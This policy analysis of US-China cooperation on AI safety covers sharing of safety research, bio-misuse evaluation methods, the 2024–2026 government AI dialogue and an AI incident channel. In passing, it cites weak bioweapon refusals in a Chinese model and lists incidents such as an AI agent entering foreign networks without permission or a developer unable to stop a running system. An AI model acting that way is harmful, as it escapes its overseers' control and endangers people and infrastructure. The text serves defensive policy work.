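RAND describes three ways in which safety work can help a rival. First, some techniques serve both safety and a rival's other aims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, works just as well when the raters favor answers that follow Communist Party ideology. Second, engineers can repurpose a safety tool, for example by using a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better. Third, research sometimes produces unexpected insights that a rival can use.

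Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, is a hard case for the 25-to-2 rule. Its main purpose is to help people check whether a model is safe. But according to RAND, its discoveries have in a few cases inspired designs that made models more efficient without making them safer. Such designs are especially useful to developers short of computing power, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

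A rule that judges projects by their safety and capability gains works better for finished techniques than for open-ended research, whose results are hard to predict. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory seek approval for a joint project to detect lying from a model's internal activity. The safety gain is uncertain, and there seems to be no capability gain. Two years later, an engineer uses their results to train models at half the cost. The project has then failed the rule, but no official could have known that when approving it. For research, an official would do better to ask who could make the most use of an unexpected result.

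The rule also doesn't cover what people do with a safer model. RAND warns that sharing safety measures, or "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations move faster and more dangerously. Similarly, American officials did not share nuclear lock technology with Pakistan because they feared that better control might encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

A safety technique can raise total risk if it leads people to use a model more in dangerous settings, such as power stations. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of a serious accident per use in these settings by 25%. If people then use the model 20% more there, total risk falls to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 times its previous level. If they use it 50% more, total risk rises to 1.125 times that level. The break-even point is an increase in use of one third. A 2% gain in capability is unlikely to cause that increase by itself,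 but greater trust in the model might.

Because of these worries, RAND prefers non-technical subjects, which also include the experience of running a safety institute and "red lines" beyond which a model deserves more concern. Such subjects are close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols. Americans might also learn from China, where all three AI regulations required some form of incident reporting as of January 2025. RAND admits that even these subjects could encourage people to take more risk.

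One objection to withholding techniques is that skilled Chinese researchers will soon discover them anyway. RAND replies that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. But if months matter, it is also dangerous for a widely used Chinese model to lack a good safeguard during them. The case for withholding is strongest for techniques that mainly add capability and weakest for those that mainly prevent harm to outsiders. Sheehan adds that Americans cannot count on staying ahead in safety testing and would want to hear about a Chinese breakthrough.

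### Safety as a cover for containment

American critics fear that safety work will help China catch up, while Chinese officials may fear that it is meant to keep China behind. Kimmel cites a recent opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The column in Jewish World Review argues that China already takes the risks seriously and that the hard part is persuading its officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. The suspicion is not new, as *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition.

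Some proposals give Chinese officials good reason to be suspicious. Plan A, for example, would have countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. A pause could keep the second-place country behind, even if that isn't the intent. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China seems to be trying to match the United States before negotiating limits.

A negotiator can test for this problem by asking whether Washington would accept the same proposal if Chinese laboratories were ahead. Washington would probably accept a common form for accident reports. It would hesitate over a freeze, and it would certainly refuse a test required only for American models.

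Vague wording makes suspicion worse. In July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel points out that governments may use such words to mean either protecting users or protecting their own technology from foreign threats. A narrow subject with a result that both sides can measure is harder to misunderstand.

### An example: testing for dangerous biology

Biological misuse is a fairly good candidate so far. Both countries worry about it, and it had the highest combined rating in Kimmel's poll. But testing for it is a form of evaluation, which is one of the two harder areas, and the tests can involve dangerous knowledge.

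The possible benefit is large. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Finding such a weakness before release is important because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

Suppose an American laboratory wants to show a Chinese one how it checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could share three different things:

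- The full package contains the test questions and answers, the elicitation prompts that get the most out of a model, and the scores of unreleased models.
- The method explains how to choose testers, how many attempts to allow, what to compare the results with, and which result should stop a release. It uses a harmless practice task, and each laboratory writes its own dangerous questions and keeps them secret.
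- The principle is a promise by both laboratories to test for biological dangers before release.

The entries below are judgements based on the tests discussed so far. A specialist who saw the actual material might change some of them.

| Test | Full package | Method | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the frontier | Possibly, through better prompts | Very little | No |
| Helps the rival | Yes, with prompts and a target for training | Slightly, with better testing skills | No |
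| Exposes secrets | Yes, about pathogens and unreleased models | Little | No |
| Openings for harm | Someone could misuse the questions | A partner could pass on a flawed method | None |
| Benefit | Large | Large if laboratories act on the results | Small |
| Feasibility | Very low | Uncertain | High |
| 25-to-2 rule | Probably fails | Probably passes | Little gain of either kind |
| Containment worry | High if China must reveal its own scores | Low if both sides test their own models | Low |

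The method passes if laboratories can learn something new from it. Suppose eighty students with no laboratory training each try to plan a harmless procedure, such as growing a safe strain of bacteria. Forty use only the internet, and 8 produce a workable plan. The other forty also use the AI model, and 20 succeed. The model has raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, which suggests that it could also help an amateur with something dangerous. A test only for forbidden text would miss this, because no student asked for anything illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found this difference in approach between American and Chinese documents, so a Chinese laboratory that tests only for illegal content would learn something useful from the method without seeing any dangerous biology.

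Without shared elicitation prompts, a dangerous model may look safe if the Chinese testers are less skilled at drawing out its best performance. The two laboratories can reduce this risk by agreeing on how hard testers must try, for example how many hours a specialist spends looking for better prompts, while keeping the prompts private. This would still be less reliable than sharing everything.

The test also improves safety only if someone acts on the result. A developer could find that its model doubles an amateur's chances and release it anyway. The method should therefore include a threshold and a response, such as adding safeguards and testing again when the success rate rises by more than an agreed amount. Bucknall and colleagues treat thresholds of this kind as a subject for protocols, so the version that passes is largely a protocol, even though its subject is an evaluation.

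The laboratories could check that they understand the method in the same way by each applying it to the same two open models, one American and one Chinese. Neither side would then have to give a rival access to an unreleased system. A large difference in the results would point to a mistake or to a flaw that one side had planted. Including a model from each country would also make it harder for anyone in Beijing to call the test a trap.

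## Setting up government talks that outlast a summit

Two laboratories could agree within a few weeks on a way to test for dangerous biology. But each would probably want its government's permission to share the method, and that permission would have to outlast the goodwill of the summit that produced it. The American and Chinese governments have started official AI talks twice. The first talks ended after one round, and the second were about two and a half months old in early December 2026.

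### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations were mismatched. Washington sent the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Beijing's delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with the United States rather than technology. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government sent an institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and authority over them.

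That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The talks may deserve less credit, since two presidents can agree on such a statement without any technical work, and they announced no way to verify it.

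The Geneva channel and the envoy's post disappeared after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Formal discussion of AI risks stopped for about two years.

Plans for government talks on AI revived at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI dialogue between their governments. Washington published no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they could start in four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to start. On 7 September, China's foreign ministry still said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, as 邵 and 冯 (2026) reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

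On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a channel for AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called this round the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, although China's foreign ministry had already described Geneva as the first meeting of an AI dialogue between the governments.

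Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington a few days later. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times, they agreed to create a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House described much the same outcome. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Chinese officials did not adopt it. Xinhua reported that on 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman promised to continue the "artificial intelligence" dialogue and stressed the central role of the United Nations. The emphasis on the UN suggests that Beijing doesn't want the two countries to settle AI rules by themselves.

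The governments also phrased the deadline slightly differently. The Chinese account put the next exchange in November, while the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported. Both differences matter less than the shared verb, because governments that promise to exchange views have not promised to limit, test or decide anything.

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the US wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen on 19 November,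 and Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks.

Bessent said the leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his claim is vague and no written statement confirms it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of what human involvement would mean. A commander might have to approve every strike, or might approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to software. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which it means or how anyone would monitor it.

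It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, so the Shenzhen summit itself could count as that exchange. But five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. UDN dated the session to 27 November but named no source. Unless one of the governments confirms that session, it is safest to count only one round.

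### Who knows and who decides

Asia Society attributes the slow progress partly to mistrust, but it stresses the expertise-authority gap between officials who understand frontier models and officials who make policy. As a result, political will among leaders produces a meeting but no follow-up work. The table summarizes Asia Society's account of the main agencies.

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks, or why it is awkward |
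|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Bessent's mandate from Trump | A small staff and no tradition of work on AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government's largest group of frontier model testers | No control over releases; all its company agreements are voluntary |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk since April 2024 | Expertise in only part of the problem |
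| National Security Agency | Cyber and AI skill, and weight in Washington | A spy agency with an offensive mission is an odd guest at early talks |
| National Cyber Director and the cyber defence agency, CISA | Coordination and network defence | No remit for biology or for how models behave |
| State Department's arms control bureau | Experience with deterrence and escalation | A poor fit for commercial decisions about model releases |
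| White House science office | A hand in national AI policy | It has concentrated on promoting AI |
| **China** | | |
| Foreign ministry | Speaks for China in AI talks | Little rank, money or technical staff of its own |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and other trade tools | No authority over the security, military or planning bodies |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments | Its main concern is online information |
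| Industry ministry and the planning commission, NDRC | Technical standards, investment, computing infrastructure | Their main concern is industrial development |
| Ministries of public security and state security | Cyber enforcement and intelligence | They seldom deal openly with foreigners |
| The military | Knowledge of military uses, and its own line to the leadership | It works outside the civilian system |
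| China AI Safety and Development Association | Members who can test models, and good relations with companies | It is a network with no official powers, and does not test models itself |

American arrangements have changed quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. An executive order that month created a classified process for testing advanced models' cyber abilities, under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

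So Bessent could explain American practice to He in some detail but could promise little of it. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That agreement would be worth describing to a Chinese delegation but hard to offer as an American commitment, because the companies could stop complying.

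China has a similar problem. Its delegation can include a vice-premier, but Asia Society thinks its formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. The Cyberspace Administration can block a public chatbot, for example, but the military reports to the leadership through its own channel. Vice-Premier He Lifeng has influence in trade and finance, and through a personal network inside the planning commission.

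Asia Society uses Geneva to test its theory and says the channel ended mainly because it was staffed by generalists. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. A new president took over eight months later, and new presidents often drop their predecessor's projects regardless of who staffs them. Technical expertise also didn't keep Burns in his post, since he had plenty and lasted four days. The lack of technical expertise better explains why Geneva led to so little in those eight months, when both governments still wanted the channel. It also fits the kind of agreement that followed, because leaders could affirm human control of nuclear weapons without any testers in the room but would have needed them to compare two sets of model evaluations.

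### Choosing leaders and participants

A large advantage of putting Bessent and He in charge is that both can reach their presidents. The heads of the Geneva delegations ranked much lower. The arrangement also uses a trade channel that already works, with staff who know each other.

The drawback is that officials discuss AI alongside everything else. In September, Bessent and He were also talking about a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. The arms control departments on both sides would be better suited to military AI because they know how accidents turn into wars, though neither government used them in Geneva. Asia Society doubts that they could handle the testing and release of commercial models, where companies have so much money at stake.

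The two jobs can go to different people. Bessent and He could keep the political lead while each names a technical deputy with the power to arrange work between rounds. CAISI is the obvious source of the American deputy, although Asia Society reports that CAISI's staff have not yet engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. China would have to choose between institutions, and could name someone from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own framework for managing frontier risks, or from Zeng Yi's safety institute in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also tests models, but it has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

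Including CAISI would create another problem, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wrote the chip rules of 16 November, and it has evaluated Chinese companies' models in ways that Beijing may consider political. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether they were talking to a safety tester or to the people who restrict their computing power. American officials have a similar worry about China's motives. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can hear that as a request for the model.

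### Exchanging information or negotiating limits

Under Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Officials would meet to share warnings about new dangers, compare ways of testing for them, and explain their rules. Private experts could cover the less sensitive subjects. A binding agreement would be welcome, but the proposal does not depend on one.

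He expects each side to get better at building AI safely and to learn roughly what precautions the other is taking. That knowledge matters for the race because leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume there is none. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger falls within a certain range, firms race only because they expect each other to race.

None of this requires trust. If Chinese officials say that they test for a certain danger, Americans can ask how many attempts each model gets at a test and which result would stop a release. Officials who have never run such tests will struggle to answer. But good answers prove only that the officials understand the danger. Sheehan admits that they may still not act on it, and the Soviet Union made smallpox into a weapon even though it understood the disease extremely well.

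Like Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander favour an exchange without negotiation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives similar advice: "talk, but don't sign anything". This caution makes sense because a written limit that nobody can verify would bind whichever country took it more seriously.

Officials could still sign a schedule, a list of contacts and a glossary without limiting any AI model, so refusing to sign anything goes too far. After a change of government, a new official who finds a scheduled meeting and a named contact has a little more reason to continue the talks than one who finds only a friendly press release.

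People who want constraints object that parallel efforts leave every company free to race. They have a point, because the same model predicts that if the pressure to get ahead is strong enough, firms will race however well they understand each other, and only a change in their incentives will slow them. Governments can change those incentives by agreeing on minimum testing or on limits to development, but they would then need to check compliance, which they can't yet do for most limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

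An exchange is therefore the better way to begin, partly because it produces things a later negotiation would need, such as common definitions and officials who know their counterparts. Its supporters should say in advance what would count as failure. If officials have met for a year and neither country has changed a test or safeguard as a result, the exchange has not done what Sheehan wants.

### What Chinese experts want from the talks

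Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University takes a position close to Sheehan's. She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and wants the two sides to work on narrow problems, with technical exchanges on evaluation, a shared vocabulary and exercises that simulate AI accidents. The two countries could run these exercises jointly, or separately if they don't want to show each other how they make decisions.

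Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, is more ambitious. He would extend the 2024 nuclear statement horizontally, by bringing in other nuclear powers and the United Nations, and vertically, by turning the principle into detailed procedures. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to prohibit. To take an example that is not Sun's, they might allow software that sorts radar images but forbid software that recommends a launch. Agreeing on such a rule would mean discussing secret systems, which makes the vertical extension far harder than the horizontal one.

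Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Even a good testing standard would probably fail if CAISI finished it before asking Chinese laboratories to adopt it. These are scholars' views, not government policy, but they suggest that a modest exchange between equals would find support in Beijing.

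### Keeping the agenda still

Public descriptions of the agenda have kept changing. In May, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In September he added runaway AI agents. By 10 November he was discussing testing models before release, and after Shenzhen he discussed military decisions. Each subject is sensible, and some widening is normal in new talks, but it makes it hard for officials to prepare. Someone who has prepared for a session on hackers can do little with a question about drones.

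The Chinese accounts have stayed general, so it is hard to know which of these subjects Beijing has accepted. Two or three fixed agenda items would help, chosen by the kind of comparison that favours biological misuse and non-state groups as topics. The military question could go to a separate group that includes officers, because neither the Treasury nor China's commerce ministry has authority over the armed forces. Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to Bessent's item on testing and would give technical deputies something specific to compare.

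The two sides also need to agree on vocabulary. Outside the Trump administration, "super intelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people. If an American official uses the term for any AI system and a Chinese official hears the usual meaning, they could leave a meeting with different ideas of what they discussed.

### Trading chips for safety

The writer Sebastian Mallaby favours loosening US chip controls in return for Chinese action on AI safety. Beijing objects loudly to the controls, so Washington has something that China wants. China may lose interest in talks that offer only advice, but gaining computing power would give it a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

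Sheehan firmly rejects this. He argues that safety is a long series of technical problems, and that a government working on them only as a concession will do it badly. In his view, Americans should walk away if Chinese officials come only to bargain. Bessent says American laboratories' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

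In such a trade, a company could also quietly abandon its safety promise the month after the chips arrived in China, and nobody could take the chips back. With rented computing, the owner of an overseas data centre can cut off a customer in minutes. If Washington ever wanted to trade, remote access would therefore be safer to offer than chips, because Washington could end it as soon as China broke the deal. In November, however, Washington restricted remote access.

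China may also value an offer of chips less than Mallaby's argument requires. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best it can buy under licence, because it is building its own chip industry. But he has an interest in making American controls look successful, and low orders for the H200 do not show that China would turn down a better processor.

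For now, Sheehan has the stronger case. A trade needs a safety commitment that outsiders can check and a rough idea of how far apart the two countries are, and negotiators have neither. But chips can still disrupt the AI talks even if they are kept off the agenda. The same officials handle both issues, and China can respond to new chip controls by cancelling an AI session even if no one has formally linked the two.

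### What happens between meetings

The Board of Trade, another new body produced by the Beijing summit in May, is a useful comparison. It began operating in late September. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, and a working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry published a short account the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

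In the same six months the AI dialogue had one confirmed round. UDN reports that the two teams also worked on the agenda and the list of participants, in person and online, which would be a good sign if true. Farm trade is an easier subject for talks because both countries have agriculture ministries and the officials already understand the goods. This supports Asia Society's argument, since the AI officials lacked the ready counterparts that the trade officials had.

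Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. To give them regular work outside a crisis, the technical deputies could hold a monthly video call, each ending with a small task, such as writing down what each country counts as a failed safety test. They would compare the two lists on the next call. Officials could set the date of each round at the end of the previous one and agree that it goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, so a minister who wants to stop the talks would have to do so openly.

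### How governments break off talks

The clearest warning that a political dispute can halt government talks comes from August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Within days, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including regular meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

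China suspended the talks even though it had its own reasons to care about most of these subjects. Suspending them was an easy way to show anger, because the harm would come slowly and fall on both countries. Beijing cancelled the military talks, which existed to prevent dangerous misunderstandings, just when its forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan. AI safety talks would be equally tempting to suspend.

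The suspended talks restarted when the leaders wanted them to. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but military talks and work on drugs resumed only when the two met again in California a year later. By November 2026, Xi was praising the results of cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal migrants. So a suspension need not be permanent, but an AI dialogue suspended for 15 months could miss several generations of models.

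China did not include trade talks among those it suspended over Taiwan in 2022. Holding the current dialogue under the trade consultations may therefore protect it somewhat from a crisis over Taiwan but leave it more exposed to a dispute over chips. One episode is weak evidence for this, and a worse crisis could halt trade talks too.

Talks can end because staff leave, even if the two governments have not quarrelled. The American side has lost the post held by its Geneva envoy, a head of CAISI after four days, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who stepped down in March 2026. The present dialogue depends heavily on Bessent, the source of most of what the public knows about it. If he left, his successor might have no interest in AI. Career officials at CAISI and the national laboratories are more likely to stay, which is another reason to give them the routine work.

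The chip rules of 16 November caused a smaller shock. China objected, but the leaders still met three days later, and the farm group met the following week. This is a mildly encouraging sign for the relationship as a whole, but weaker evidence about the AI dialogue, because nobody has confirmed that its officials met after the new rules.

### Grading the present dialogue

| Arrangement | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
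|---|---|---|
| Geneva channel (2024) | One round, then a new American president | Lapsed before it was operating |
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | A statement by both presidents, with no announced way to check it | Announced |
| AI dialogue (2026) | One confirmed round, and an unconfirmed session on 27 November | Announced |
| Human control of military AI (November 2026) | Bessent's account alone | Below announced |

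The AI dialogue is near the top of its grade because it has named leaders and has held a first meeting, which is more than many announced arrangements achieve. It lacks a public schedule, known technical participants and any published result. A confirmed second round with a date for the third would bring it close to operating, and regular contact between named testers would show that it is operating.

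The talks could count as "tested" only after a shock on the scale of the one in 2022. Even then, an outsider should judge them by whether the technical deputies held their next monthly call, rather than by the ministers' statements.

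## Building a channel to report AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so that neither has to guess what happened when something goes wrong with the other's AI. They already have two crisis lines, but in the best-known cases where those lines failed, nobody in Beijing would take the call.

### Three older channels

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while sending some of their messages by ordinary telegram. A messenger collected cables from the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the ambassador later recalled that his staff could only pray the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

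The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963. It went into service 71 days later, on 30 August. They could move that fast because the agreement specified the cables, machines and codes. The hotline carried typed text rather than voices, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages around the clock so they would notice faults quickly.

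Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis almost four years later, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship. Moscow could have mistaken those aircraft for an attack on its partner Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were only going to investigate, and asked the Soviet premier to tell the others concerned. The premier replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Ruhl also lists the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the crises in which leaders used the hotline. It helped much less there, because Moscow had invaded deliberately and had no mistake to explain.

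The American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. Officers from both sides are supposed to meet every year to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents, but they can't use the agreement to reach each other in an emergency. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew for 11 days. Officers discussed the collision under the agreement that September, but they could not settle the dispute about whether American aircraft may spy from just outside Chinese airspace. China cancelled the meetings over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024.

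The third channel, the Defense Telephone Link, has connected the two militaries since 2008. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the link. Kimmel notes that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Why calls go unanswered

According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), Chinese officials also left calls on the leaders' hotline unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 collision. The two militaries had no telephone link of their own in 2001. By 2023 they had had one for 15 years, but the call that year still failed, so better equipment is unlikely to solve the problem.

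Refusing a call, like suspending talks, lets a government show anger while giving up little. China's defence ministry said after the balloon incident that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Elmgren and Koh describe a similar case in 2022, when China cancelled so many of the military talks around the telephone link that the link became unusable, although China never formally suspended it.

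Chinese officers may also have nothing they are allowed to say. Until the leadership has chosen a position, an officer who answers the phone risks contradicting what it later decides, so not answering is safer for his career. Chinese officials have also long objected that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which encourages them to do so. This is risk compensation, the same effect that can cancel the benefit of safety research.

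China does sometimes answer. Ruhl reports that the two militaries apparently used the telephone link in 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack before the US election. Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, allegedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. The Chinese side needed that information and had suffered no recent humiliation that would make accepting it awkward. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that people answer when they want the caller's information and answering doesn't look like giving in.

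A channel for reporting AI incidents should work even when officials refuse to talk. A written notice can go to a duty officer, who only has to confirm that it arrived, so a minister who is refusing calls can still learn what happened. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called the value of an AI hotline questionable because earlier US-China crisis lines had worked so badly. That criticism is fair for a telephone line but weaker for a text link, though a government may read a notice and still not believe it.

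### A standing dialogue around the channel

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, want to put the channel inside a permanent body. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose four functions for it:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules
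- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Incidents in which military AI causes trouble in the physical world, such as when a drone strays, would still go through existing defence channels.

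Godek and Elmgren take the MMCA as their model despite its history of interruptions. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue that meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both sides. The MMCA partly fits that description, because officers resumed meeting after each interruption. Routine work also helps with notices, because people who have spent a year agreeing on what "loss of control" means will read an urgent message about it more accurately than people who have never discussed it.

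The drawback is that a government angry enough to cancel the meetings may cancel the notices too. The two sides could agree in writing that notices continue when meetings stop. China might break that promise, but it would need a separate decision to do so. Under a single arrangement, the notices would stop along with everything else.

### What counts as an incident

An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. Neither government has answered publicly. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described the American proposal as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security. After a speech by Scott Bessent in November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described a channel for serious incidents involving each country's own models. An American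 stock market crash caused by a French model would fit the first description but not the second.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident more carefully, as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised. The event must also endanger life or property so badly that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude clear attacks by a state and slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

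That definition would be hard to apply on the first day of an incident. An AI agent that has just entered a foreign water company's network may not have endangered anyone yet, but a warning is most useful then. Excluding state attacks also requires the sender to know who was responsible, and investigators often establish that last.

A short list of visible events would work better. A government could send a notice when an AI system has entered computers in the other country without permission, when someone has stolen a frontier model, or when a developer cannot stop a system that is running. The sender would not need to know the cause. This would produce more notices, some of them trivial, but handling a trivial notice every few weeks would keep the staff in practice.

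Ruhl would also have each country announce major training runs and new military AI systems in advance, much as a 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents required advance notice of some missile launches. Such notices could prevent misunderstandings, but a rival could also learn from them how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge can lead both sides to cut precautions, so countries would be wiser to start with accidents.

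### What companies have to tell their governments

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that governments' lack of information to share is a more urgent problem than whether officials will use the channel, because American and Chinese AI companies don't currently supply the information it would need.

No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin note that two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no reporting duty or deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report break-ins and other incidents. It is not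 a regulator, so somebody else would have to make its recommendations binding.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours. These laws are less useful than their short deadlines make them look. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. The reports also go to a state office rather than to Washington, where an international channel needs them.

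China's government has much more power over its companies. Its AI regulations include incident reporting, and cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. But these rules mainly concern the owner of the damaged network, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign company might not have to report it under them. Lee and Hedlin add that the expertise-authority gap is an obstacle here too, because many of the best specialists work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs.

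The proposed remedy for the United States is a mandatory testing policy and external auditors whom the companies neither choose nor pay. For China, the proposal is that the internet regulator define what companies must report while technical bodies develop the tests. Better-funded testers would also help, because the US government has to judge whether a company's account of an incident is plausible before sending it to Beijing under an official signature. Its testing centre, CAISI, has about $15 million a year, while Britain's institute has nearly $90 million.

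Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped but would build the channel anyway, because waiting for mature rules could take too long. Their argument is stronger, partly because news of incidents also comes from victims and outside researchers, who often notice them first. Lee and Hedlin's point still matters for interpreting the channel, because until companies are required to report incidents, a lack of reports from the other side won't mean that none occurred.

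### Writing, sending and checking a notice

Johnson's 1967 message is a good pattern for a notice. He described what had happened, what his forces were doing, what they were not doing, and what he wanted the other side to do. An AI notice could follow the same order:

- what happened, when, and how the sender found out
- whether the system is still running, and who is trying to stop it
- which computers in the receiving country it may have reached
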